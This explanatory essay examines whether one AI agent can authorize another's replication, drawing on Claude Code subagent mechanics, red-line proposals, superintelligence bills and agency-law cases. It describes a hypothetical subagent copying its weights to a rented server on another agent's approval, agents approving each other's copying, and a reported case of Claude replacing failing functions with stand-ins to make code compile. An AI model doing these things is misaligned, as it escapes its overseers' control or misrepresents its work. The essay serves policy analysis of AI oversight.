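# Whether an AI system can authorize the replication of another AI system

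## What happens when one AI system starts copies of another?

AI self-replication occurs when an AI system makes further AI systems. Proposals to ban it usually exempt copying that a human has approved. That exemption is easy to apply when one person approves or refuses a request from one program. But AI systems now often run in chains, where a person approves one system, that system starts several others, and each of those may start more. Whether approval from a system in the middle of the chain can count as the human approval that the exemption requires depends a good deal on what happens inside the chain.

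### The parts of a chain

A *model* is a trained AI system, stored as one or more large files of numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to input. The files do nothing until a computer loads them and gives the model a task. Each running session is called an *instance* and has its own task and its own memory of the session so far. Thousands of instances can run from one stored model at once, and they share no information unless a program passes messages between them.

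An *agent* is an instance with tools. The software around it lets it run commands, change files or search the web, and continue for many steps without a person typing each instruction. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task and starts other agents to do the parts, and a *subagent* is an agent started by another agent. These are roles, and one agent can fill both. *Subagents in the SDK*, a developer page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, defines subagents as separate agent instances that a main agent can spawn. Spawning one opens another session of the same stored model, without copying the file of weights.

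### An ordinary run

Claude Code, Anthropic's program for software work, makes a convenient case, because Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* sets out the mechanism in detail.

A person starts the run by typing a task and choosing how much the agent may do without asking. In the default mode, the program prompts the person for approval before any action that needs permission. Other modes accept file edits automatically, leave the decision to a classifier, or skip nearly all the prompts.

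Claude then decides whether to delegate by comparing the task with the program's short descriptions of each type of subagent. A person can ask for a particular subagent by name, but doesn't have to. To start one, Claude calls a function named Agent. Because a model can only produce text, it does this by writing a request in a fixed format. The surrounding program recognises the request and opens a new session, where the subagent begins work.

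A subagent gets most of its information about a task from Claude. Unless it is a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation, it doesn't receive the person's own messages. It works from a message Claude writes and the project's standing instruction files, even when the person asks for the subagent by name. The subagent therefore gets Claude's paraphrase of what the person wants, and if it starts another subagent, that one works from a paraphrase of Claude's version.

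By default, a subagent inherits the main conversation's tools, with a few exceptions, and its permission mode. It can also inherit credentials, such as the passwords, keys and tokens used to access outside systems. If the orchestrator is already connected to an outside service, a subagent set up to use that service shares the connection. When a background subagent asks for permission and the person grants it for the rest of the session, the program applies the grant to the whole session, including the main conversation.

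An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an office agent that books a meeting, summarises a financial report and emails the highlights to three people, using a separate agent for each job. According to the article, in most current systems "no one explicitly" authorized the email agent to read the report. Each later agent either reuses the first agent's token, which gives it more access than its job requires, or works without one, so that no record connects its actions to the person who clicked "Allow". The author is developing a protocol meant to fix this and so has an interest in the problem looking serious, but the description of inherited access fits Anthropic's documentation of its own product. Engineers can narrow a credential's permissions as it passes from one agent to the next, but only if they set up the system to do so.

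When a subagent finishes, it returns a report to the agent that started it. In an interactive session, the person receives only the summaries from the top layer of subagents, but can open a panel to see the layers beneath.

### Three acts called replication

People use "replication" for three different acts, and each leaves a different set of people able to stop the result.

In the run above, the model starts another instance of itself. The new session runs on servers belonging to the developer or to a cloud company that hosts the model. Each step it takes is another request to those servers, and only its work remains once it stops. The person can stop it from within the session, and the company running the servers can stop it by refusing the requests. A usage limit on the account can also end it, since Anthropic counts a subagent's requests toward the same limits as the main conversation.

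Starting a different model takes the same function call with a different model name. In Claude Code, the orchestrator can name the model when it starts a subagent, and its choice overrides the one in the subagent's definition unless the user or the organisation has restricted the options. Sometimes the model differs by default, as when a Claude subscriber's main conversation runs on Anthropic's Fable model and the built-in search subagent runs on Opus. If one company serves both models, the means of stopping the new agent stay the same. If a second company serves the new model, that company and whoever holds the account there can stop it. Someone who approved an agent because they trusted how its model behaves has learned little about a different model, so their approval fits the new agent less well. It is also debatable whether starting a different model counts as "self-replication".

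Copying the weights duplicates the stored model so that it can run on another machine. The developer cannot stop the copy by ending the session, closing the account or shutting down the original model. Only those who control the new machine, such as the company that rents it out or whoever has the login, can stop the copy, and they first have to know that it exists. If the agent that made the copy rented the machine, the agent has the login. The copy can also be used to run any number of new instances, and anyone with access to the file can copy it again, so an investigator who finds one copy still doesn't know how many there are.

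Starting a new instance can look, from outside, very much like copying the model's weights to another machine. An agent might install its surrounding software on a rented server while the model stays where it was, with the software sending requests back to the developer. The developer can still stop the new instance by refusing those requests, which it could not do if the weights had moved.

### Engineer H, orchestrator A and subagent B

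Suppose an engineer approves an orchestrator for a software task. The orchestrator starts 10 subagents, each of those starts 10 more, and each of those starts another 10. One human approval has then led to 1,110 new agents (10 + 100 + 1,000).

H's approval is the *root approval*, from which everything else starts. The sequence from H through A to any one of the thousand agents at the bottom is a *delegation chain*, in which each agent acts on authority received from the one before. A *human link* is a step at which a human, rather than an AI system, approves the next copy. Each of these chains has one human link, at the top. A started only 10 of the 1,110 copies, and agents that H may never have heard of started the other 1,100.

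The default settings of Claude Code permit all of this. Subagents can nest three layers below the main conversation. Only 20 may run at once, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session. An orchestrator could therefore build the whole tree with 12 running at a time, with one in the first layer, one in the second and ten in the third, starting each new group as the last one finishes. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a blog post from a company that sells add-ons for the program, subagents could not start their own subagents until an update on 9 June 2026, which at first allowed five layers. Another agent program, OpenClaw, still allows five by default and limits how many agents may be active at once, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. If each agent started ten more, five layers would contain 111,110 agents.

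Now one of A's first ten subagents, B, asks A whether it may copy itself to a rented server. A says yes.

"Copy itself" here means copying the weights. B could do this only if it had access to the weights file, as it might on the machines of a company that hosts a model itself. An agent that reaches its model over the internet doesn't have that access. B asking A rather than H is realistic, because Claude Code doesn't give subagents the function for asking the user a question, but a subagent that has the messaging function can write to the main conversation, where A is.

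### The present scale

Chains of this size already do commercial work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days in May 2026, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model for much of the job, so he is reporting on his employer's product.

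He ran about 50 "workflows", each a loop that sets agents to work on one item after another. Typically one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults and one fixed them. At times 64 instances ran at once, as Claude Code's limit of 20 doesn't apply to workflow agents. The translation stage alone covered 1,448 files. If the loop started four new agents for every file, that stage used 5,792 instances.

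According to Sumner, he asked Claude for the workflows, Claude wrote them, and the workflows started the agents. He read the outputs for problems and told Claude to edit the loop. Early on, agents working in the same directory began to interfere with each other's files, so he had Claude add a rule against the commands responsible. Later, Claude took the goal of getting the code to compile as a reason to replace failing functions with stand-ins, and he had the instructions changed again. Sumner was one engineer closely supervising the process, but he does not describe approving any agent individually, and with 64 running at a time it is hard to see how he could have done so with any care.

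The second figure is much larger but comes with less information about how the agents were started. Aditya Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Shirin Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. If most of the agents ran for only a few hours, the number started over the month was many times higher.

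Neither reporter says how many of the 30,000 were started by a person and how many by another agent. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives a fuller version of the same company figures and describes the checks on agents, but it doesn't give this breakdown either. An automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those cases a week go to humans. These checks cover what agents do once they are running, so an agent can pass all of them without a human having approved its start. Anthropic also says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured, and that a human supervises even where Claude "leads". That suggests there is a person somewhere near the top of most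 of these chains, but it doesn't explain how agents lower down are started.

### Permission to copy and the power to approve copies

In the first half of the example, nobody below H asks for approval. H lets A use the Agent function, the default settings extend that access to the next two layers, and 111 agents use the function. Each of them has *permission to make a copy*, in the sense of starting an instance. In Claude Code, an agent has this permission if the function is on its list of tools, and a person can add or remove the function by editing a line in a file.

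When A answers yes to B's question, it acts as though it held the *power to approve*, meaning that its yes to copying counts as authorization for whoever receives it. Permission to copy does not include that power, just as a driving licence does not entitle its holder to issue licences. H approved A for a software task, and in doing so did not mention copying weights to rented machines or appoint A to decide whether others may.

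Claude Code distinguishes, up to a point, between an agent's approval and the user's. Permission prompts go to the user, whichever agent triggers them. When a subagent reports back, the program adds a header stating that any claim of approval inside the report carries no authority from the user. A's approval would therefore grant no permission by itself. If H had left the program in its default mode, H would normally see a prompt with B's name on it when B tried to send the file. The prompt would show a command, however, and H would have to notice that the command copies an AI system. If H had chosen at the outset to skip the prompts, B could probably send the file without any further question to H, and only A would have approved the copy.

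## What do proposed bans on AI self-replication say about who must approve?

Proposed bans on AI self-replication appear mainly in lists of "red lines", prohibitions that supporters want governments to agree on internationally. Later lists refer to one sentence from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which participants adopted in Beijing that March, states that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval ...". A second sentence extends the rule to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

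Other groups have since written their own versions. In March 2025, the World Economic Forum published *AI red lines*, by nine members of one of its councils, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They object to "unauthorized self-replication" in the introduction, while their list says that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, gives examples of possible red lines in its FAQ. One would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate".

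In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform or overpower people. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of the British bill by the campaign group ControlAI, has no clause on replication. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who sponsored the American bill, mention no such clause in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). The table includes both bills because they require approval for other things.

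| Text | What it would ban | Who must approve | Delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | An AI system's ability to copy or improve itself, or to create systems of similar or greater abilities | A human, who must approve explicitly and also assist | Not mentioned |
| World Economic Forum, March 2025 | "Unauthorized self-replication"; autonomous copying | No approver named | Not mentioned |
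| Global Call, 2025 | Developing or deploying systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves | A human, explicitly | Not for replication, but another example bars delegating nuclear launch authority |
| Pro-Human Declaration, 2026 | Designing systems so that they can self-replicate | No exception for approval | A separate clause leaves humans to choose which decisions to delegate |
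| UK bill, ControlAI draft, 2026 | Superintelligence and automated AI research; no replication clause | For AI research, a natural person before "each material stage" | Not mentioned |
| US bill, summary by Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Superintelligence, with a pause on advanced AI; no replication clause listed | For advanced AI, a new federal agency | Not mentioned |

None of the six proposals addresses a human letting an AI system decide about copying. The Global Call prohibits delegating nuclear decisions to AI systems in one example, but its replication example has no such provision. The Pro-Human Declaration lets humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Taken alone, that clause would let engineer H give orchestrator A the power to approve copies, but the declaration also rules out building the self-replicating system that A would be approving.

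### The Beijing sentence, word by word

The words "be able to" make the Beijing rule apply to what a system can do, not only to what it does. Subagent B would break an ordinary ban on copying by sending its weights to a rented server, but it crosses the Beijing line if it could send them without a human's approval, even if it never tries. IDAIS puts the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. If H chose to skip the permission prompts and B can reach the weights file, B could have sent the weights even if H had objected, so showing that H happened to agree wouldn't help the developer.

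The Global Call cites a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which the median expert forecast was that AI systems would be able to replicate and spread on the internet by 2027. Once a model can replicate, its developer can comply with a ban only by requiring a human to grant access to the means of copying.

The statement doesn't define "itself", which is difficult to apply to software. A and B may be two instances of one stored model, with the same weights. If "itself" refers to the model, every subagent running that model is a copy, and the engineer who had Claude translate the Bun program used thousands of them. If it refers to the running session, an ordinary subagent isn't an exact copy, because it has its own task and memory. The wording also doesn't cover two different models copying each other's weights, since neither would have copied itself.

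"Explicit" excludes approval by silence or by default. H approved a software task, and the program's settings allowed further layers of agents that H never mentioned. But explicit approval can be very general. If H had written "start as many agents as you need", H would have explicitly approved copying without knowing how many copies would be made or by which agents.

The word "human" rules out approval by A, at least when A is speaking for itself, but it doesn't specify which human must approve. H would qualify, but so would a stranger who sends B a message. The Global Call's word, "authorization", is slightly more specific than "approval", because in ordinary use only someone with authority over a thing can authorize it.

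The strictest requirement is "assistance", which the Global Call leaves out. IDAIS requires both "approval" and "assistance", so a human who approves the copying but leaves it to the machine has met only half the condition. Combined with "be able to", this seems to require that the system cannot finish the copying unless a person does part of it, perhaps by entering a password that no agent holds. That would block B's copy to the rented server even if H had approved it in advance. A looser reading is possible, in which H assisted with everything that followed by installing the program and supplying the account.

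The extension to new systems "of similar or greater abilities" presumably compares the new system with its maker, so a weaker subagent seems to fall outside it. The word "includes" before the extension leaves room for other cases, but it would be a stretch to describe starting a smaller, different model as copying "itself". If A ran on a strong model and all 1,110 agents below it ran on a weaker one, A could start its ten without human approval. Those ten would then start agents as able as themselves, so the rule would apply again from there, provided that starting an existing model counts as "creating" a system. An orchestrator could avoid that by starting all the weaker agents itself.

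A weak subagent can still be harmful, because what an agent can do depends partly on its tools and credentials. A weaker model with access to a company's servers may do more damage than a stronger one without it. A thousand weak agents working together might also outperform A. IDAIS doesn't specify whether to measure the abilities of each agent or of the group.

### Four test cases

All four red-line texts condemn A copying its own weights to another machine without asking anyone. They differ on whose failure it is, since the Forum text addresses the system's behaviour, while the Global Call and the Pro-Human Declaration address the people who built it. The Global Call allows the copy if H agrees beforehand. The Beijing statement also requires H to help, and the Pro-Human Declaration condemns the copy even if H agrees.

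The proposed bans are hard to apply when an AI system merely starts another instance of its own model. Read strictly, the Pro-Human Declaration forbids the design of any program whose agents can start copies of themselves. It may have been intended to cover only the copying of weights, but the term "self-replicate" doesn't distinguish that from starting another instance.

Three of the four texts do not apply when A starts a different model, because their terms ("copies of themselves", "replicating themselves" and "self-replicate") describe a system making more of itself. Only the Beijing statement might apply, because it extends to new systems. An agent seeking help from outside its own model family could start any number of other models without being covered by the Forum's or the Global Call's wording.

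In the remaining case, B asks A whether it may copy its weights, A agrees, and B goes ahead. The Beijing statement and the Global Call rule this out because no human has approved. The Pro-Human Declaration rules it out regardless of whether A agrees. Under the Forum's introductory wording, B can argue that its copying was authorized. B can also argue that it did not act "autonomously", since it asked another party and waited for the reply.

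None of the texts prohibits what A did. They cover systems that replicate and developers who build such systems, and A only gave an answer. To cover this case, they would also need to prohibit AI systems from approving replication.

### Two AI systems approving each other

The Forum uses the word "unauthorized" without specifying who must authorize replication, so two AI systems could approve each other's requests. If A approves B's request to replicate and B then approves A's, both copies have an authorization on record, although no person took part.

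An AI system that needs another AI's approval to replicate can start a subagent, instruct it as it chooses and ask it for approval. If both run on the same model, the approver is another instance of the system asking for permission. A rule that accepted the subagent's approval would not restrict replication.

One possible defense of the Forum's wording is that A's approval authorizes nothing, because nobody gave A the authority to approve. That is right in ordinary usage, but it depends on a rule about who holds the authority and whether they can delegate it. The Forum's article contains no such rule, and both points are in dispute when the candidate is an AI system.

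Adding the word "human" to the approval requirement would not by itself stop AI systems from approving each other's replication, because a human could delegate the decision to one of them. Suppose a human, H, approves an AI system, A, and tells it to decide on any further copies. A approves B's copying, and B's copy approves the next one. Each can trace its permission back to H, but AI systems make every decision after the first.

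The effect of requiring "human" authorization therefore depends on whether a human must approve every copy or only start the chain of approvals. In the chain where H approved A and 1,110 further agents followed, counting each new instance as a copy, all 1,110 have human approval if an approval is valid whenever it descends from a human's, but none has it if a human must approve each copy. "Explicit human authorization" fits either rule. To close the gap, a text would have to require a human to approve every copy, though an obvious objection is that a person would have to be asked 1,110 times.

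### When a human's yes might change nothing

The World Economic Forum paper separates unacceptable uses of AI, which people must avoid, from unacceptable behaviours, which an AI system must avoid even "in the service of a human request". It lists self-replication among the behaviours. If a human's request can't excuse the copying, perhaps a human's approval can't either, in which case it would make no difference whether H or A approved it.

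The paper's example supports a narrower conclusion. In it, an agent must not conduct improper surveillance through webcams, even if this would help satisfy a legitimate request. The person asked for help, and the agent chose surveillance as the means. By analogy, B may not copy itself just because copying would speed up the software task that H set. The example doesn't rule out H deciding separately to have B copied.

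The article's list gives evidence for both readings. The entry on physical attacks has a possible exception for "explicitly authorized contexts", and the entry on private information allows disclosure with authorization. The entry on replication has no such exception, which suggests that none was intended. But "unauthorized" and "autonomously" would be odd words to choose if no copying were ever acceptable. The stated reason for the ban is that self-replication undermines human control, and that reason is weaker when a person has chosen to make the copy and can shut it down. The narrower reading fits the article better, but the strict one is possible.

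A ban without exceptions removes any incentive for an agent to talk a person into approving replication, and it doesn't depend on that person understanding what a prompt means. But it would also prohibit harmless work. A company that hosts a model has to copy the weights whenever it adds machines, and the ban would apply if the model's own agent did the copying under an engineer's supervision.

The Global Call defines red lines in its FAQ as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", yet its replication example allows for human authorization. These are consistent if the ban covers only replication without authorization, because an approved copy would then fall outside it. That makes the meaning of "authorization" more important, since it determines how much a rule that is meant to be absolute covers.

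The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, does not address approval. It would forbid starting "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless there are means to monitor and halt the systems. If the same test were applied to replication, the result would depend on who could still stop the copy, regardless of A's answer to B. The copy would probably fail the test if B rented the server and only B had the login.

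### What the two superintelligence bills require

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026, warned Parliament of AI "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The ControlAI draft regulates replication only indirectly, by restricting the development of skills such as breaking into computer systems and obtaining enough money to acquire infrastructure. Either skill could help an AI system set up a copy elsewhere. The draft predates the bill's introduction, so the version before Parliament may differ.

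The draft defines human involvement more exactly than any of the red-line texts. Under the draft, an AI system has a skill "independently" even when a person takes part, if that part is "nominal or perfunctory" or if the person only supplies resources or access at the system's direction. A would probably still count as independent if an engineer approved its requests without reading them, or typed in a password because A asked for it, although the Beijing statement might accept typing the password as "assistance".

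The draft also bans AI research by systems that act with "material autonomy", meaning that a system influences the aims or methods of the research and no natural person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage". A single human approval at the outset is therefore not enough. Someone drafting a replication clause could use the same wording but would have to define a stage, because starting the thousand agents at the bottom of H's chain might count as one stage or a thousand.

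The American bill would make the government the approver. Companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) adds that any company building or selling advanced AI, defined as AI trained with at least 10^25 operations, would need a charter from the department. These approvals apply to companies and their products, and the sponsors' summary describes no role for the department when one instance of an approved model starts another.

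Casar came closest to addressing replication in a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. He said the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". That could cover an agent that trains a new model, but hardly one that starts an existing model. Roll Call's account of the characteristics the bill forbids includes deceiving humans and an AI system modifying its own functions, but doesn't mention copying. That account is only a summary, so the full bill may still address it.

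Neither bill has good prospects. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the British government would not support Sobel's, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the American one as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Another American proposal does name self-replication. The Office of Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes a programme to develop ways to monitor for and prevent it, but this is a research bill and does not address who must approve self-replication.

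### Principles awaiting definitions

It may seem unfair to read the red-line texts as statutes. The Global Call doesn't endorse any specific red line and leaves exact definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". IDAIS describes its list as non-exhaustive and asks for methods to implement the lines before there is a meaningful risk of systems crossing them. The Forum text says that including a line doesn't mean recommending it for regulation, and that definitions need much more work. A one-sentence principle can't settle what counts as a copy or how to compare two systems' abilities.

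This answers most of the problems with the Beijing sentence well. It is a weaker defence of a text that names no approver, because naming one takes a single word, which IDAIS included. The Global Call also sets the end of 2026 as the deadline for governments to reach a political agreement, which leaves little time to settle what each phrase means.

The Global Call's FAQ attributes its replication example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but the example omits the Beijing statement's requirement of human assistance. Elsewhere, the FAQ describes the Beijing statement as restricting systems that can replicate "without human oversight", which is a different condition from approval. For example, automatic monitors on Anthropic's internal platform refer a few cases to people. A negotiator could reasonably call this human oversight, but the monitors don't require anyone to approve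 an agent before it starts.

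## Can an AI system give approval, or only hand on a human's?

If subagent B asks orchestrator A for permission to copy its weights to a rented server and A says yes, how much that answer counts depends on A's role.

A might be a *source* of authority, like a homeowner who can let a visitor in without anyone else's approval because the house is theirs. A might be a *delegate*, like an office manager who judges each expense claim but can approve claims only because the company gave them that power. Or A might be an *instrument*, like a ticket gate at a station, which applies a decision the railway has already made about who may travel.

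If an approval has to be human, an AI system can convey it but cannot be its source. If engineer H has decided that B may copy itself, A can pass the decision on, and the approval is still H's. The case is more difficult when H delegates the decision to A, because a human granted the power but an AI system made the choice.

Whether A is a delegate or an instrument depends on how much H decided beforehand. If H wrote "B may copy its weights once, to the backup server, before Friday", A only has to check the details and reply. If H wrote "allow any copying that would help", A has to judge what would help. Many real instructions would fall in between, such as "allow copying if the tests need another machine", which sets a condition but leaves A to decide whether the tests meet it. An AI system is also a less reliable instrument than an ordinary program, because it interprets requests in ordinary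 language and B could phrase a request misleadingly. H could avoid that by having an ordinary program compare the server's address with a list.

In the running example, H approved only a software task, so A had no decision about replication to pass on and no power to make that decision itself. A's approval could count only if the law supplied the authority that H did not. Courts and legislatures made most of the relevant rules for sales agents, ministers and police. Those rules apply to A and B only by analogy, but they address the same problem of one party exercising a power that belongs to another.

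### Programs as tools of the people who use them

In law, an *agent* is someone who acts for another person, the *principal*. This meaning is unrelated to software agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

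A comment to section 1.04, which defines "person" among other terms, states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool.

Under this rule, H cannot appoint A to approve copying, any more than H could appoint a calculator. When A communicates with B, one of H's tools is sending a message to another. Although the words "at present" allow for change, and no program in 2006 could run a chain of agents, the comment depends on legal status, which doesn't follow from ability. A company has no mind but can be a principal because the law makes it a person. The law has not made programs persons, however well they reason.

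A tool can still commit its user to a contract. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every American state except New York has adopted, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* has the same wording. The model law's official comments give the example of a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier, whose computer confirms the order and processes the shipment without anyone looking at it. A contract normally requires people to intend it, and according to the comments, that intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine".

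Suppose B rents the server through H's account, and the hosting company's system accepts the order automatically. Under section 14, H may owe the rent even if H didn't know about the order. But A's yes to B is not a contract, because the Act covers only dealings between two or more persons, and H is the only person behind both A and B. So H could have to pay for a server that holds a copy H never approved.

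The Act's drafters considered AI. Their comments describe an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", able to act only within its programming. They add that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. A wider definition would probably mean that more of what A does could bind H, but it wouldn't give A any authority of its own.

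### A letter that nobody had decided to send

Contract law doesn't always require a human decision, because courts can infer intention from how someone set up the machine. Rules on official approval may be stricter. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision.

In late 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, typed some details into a template. The system produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January 2015 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano didn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The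 tax office later maintained that it had never decided whether to waive the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part.

All three judges thought the letter naturally read as Pintarich had understood it, to mean that the payment would clear his whole debt. Two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, nevertheless held that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest. They held that a decision required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expressed it. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much.

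Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He wrote that the expectation of a human mind behind each decision may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Some Australian statutes already let computer programs make decisions that stand as an agency's own, and he cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example.

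Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that Pintarich tried and failed to take the case to the High Court, and warns that the tax office could make the same argument about other automated letters. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible and modern reading of "decision".

Under the majority's test, A's yes would not count as approval. H had reached no conclusion about B's copying, so an "approved" message from H's software would express a decision that no human had made. If H had already decided that B could make the copy, A's message would be the outward act that completes the decision.

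Kerr's approach would help A less than it might seem to, because he relied on Celantano's authority to waive the interest. He contrasted this with a tax demand from a dog catcher, which the recipient could safely ignore. Similarly, H's approval of a software task gives A little or no authority to copy weights. The statutes Kerr cited also suggest that a legislature can let a program decide but has to provide for it.

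The comparison with Pintarich's case is limited. There, a template inserted a sentence that the officer didn't expect, and no program weighed the request and granted it, but A might have considered B's request at length. The majority didn't have to decide whether a machine's reasoning could count as a "mental process", and even if it could, the process would be A's and not H's.

### The rule that a delegate may not delegate

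Even if A could hold delegated power as a person can, despite the *Restatement*, the authorization for B's copy would still be doubtful, because the law restricts *subdelegation*, the passing on of delegated power. Under an old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not subdelegate.

An agent normally can't hand the job to someone else, because people choose an agent out of confidence in that particular person. The English Court of Appeal gave this reason in *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), a case about the sale of a ship. For example, a person who hires a surgeon hasn't agreed to be operated on by whoever that surgeon recommends.

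The court treated this as a default rule that does not apply if the principal has agreed to subdelegation. The principal can agree expressly, or a court can infer agreement from the parties' behaviour, the custom of the trade or the nature of the business. An unforeseen emergency can also justify subdelegation. American law makes another exception for routine acts that require no judgement. For example, an estate agent who must negotiate the price of a house personally can have an assistant post the contract.

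Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* applies these ideas to subagents. In law, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

An agent's authority can be actual or apparent. An agent has *actual authority* when the principal's words or actions lead it to reasonably believe that the principal wants the act done. *Apparent authority* depends on what an outsider reasonably believes, but that belief must also come from something the principal said or did, so an agent can't create its own authority by claiming to have it.

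If these rules applied to software, A would have actual authority to start its ten subagents, because H gave it the function for starting them and a task large enough to need help. But it would be hard to argue that A reasonably believed H wanted a copy of the model on a rented server. B couldn't rely on apparent authority either, because H had given B no sign that A could approve copying, and B's only evidence was A's own answer.

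Custom might eventually change this. If engineers routinely let orchestrators approve the copying of weights, an orchestrator could reasonably infer permission from silence. So far, the customs of agent software concern starting instances. Default settings allow that, but they don't show that users accept AI approval for copying weights.

### Ministers and their officials

Government could hardly function if ministers had to do everything personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory. Regulations gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, but an assistant secretary in the ministry made the decision. The company argued that a commissioner should have made it in person, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

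The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) quotes the central passage of Lord Greene's judgment. He reasoned that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and that Parliament must therefore expect responsible officials to exercise them. He also held that the official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's own. The minister must answer to Parliament for it, and for giving an important matter to an official too junior to handle it. On this view the official is not a delegate, so the maxim doesn't apply.

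*Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, a summary of the case, includes his further point that a court couldn't examine whether the requisition was reasonable, only whether the ministry had acted in good faith and within the power Parliament had given it. When courts defer that far on the merits, the requirement that the right person make the decision is one of the few they can enforce.

A seems to have a promising argument from *Carltona*, though *Adams* shows where it can fail. The argument is that H cannot attend personally to 1,110 agents, so H must have expected A to decide on H's behalf, and A's approval therefore counts as H's.

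In 1973, the British government was detaining suspected terrorists in Northern Ireland without trial. The law allowed detention "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. A separate paragraph allowed either the Secretary of State or a junior minister to sign a detention order. A junior minister signed the one for Gerry Adams, who later led the political party Sinn Féin. Adams tried to escape twice, and courts sentenced him to 18 months and then three years for the attempts.

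In 2009, Adams learned that a government lawyer had advised in 1974 that the Secretary of State probably had to consider each case personally. There was no evidence that William Whitelaw, the Secretary of State in 1973, had considered Adams's. Adams appealed, and in 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the detention order was invalid. It quashed both escape convictions because they required the custody to have been lawful.

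Lord Kerr, who wrote the judgment, relied most on the wording of the law. The law dealt with making an order and signing it in separate paragraphs, and only the paragraph on signing mentioned junior ministers. It also described the document they signed as an order "of the Secretary of State". He concluded that Parliament had let junior ministers sign the order but required the Secretary of State to make the decision personally.

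Two further considerations supported the same conclusion. The power was grave, since it allowed the government to lock someone up without trial and possibly without limit. One person could also practically exercise it, since Merlyn Rees, Whitelaw's second successor, had considered every order himself. Kerr contrasted this with *Doody*, an earlier case in which the courts let junior ministers set the minimum terms that life prisoners had to serve. There were 274 such cases in 1990 alone, the prisoners had already been tried, and the junior ministers were answerable to Parliament.

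Judges have disagreed about whether the gravity of a power affects who may exercise it. In a 1976 case about a power to seek the closure of companies, Mr Justice Brightman found no legal distinction between grave powers and ordinary ones. Kerr thought this was wrong and that gravity helps to show what Parliament intended. He also doubted whether courts should presume that *Carltona* applies, though he didn't need to settle the point.

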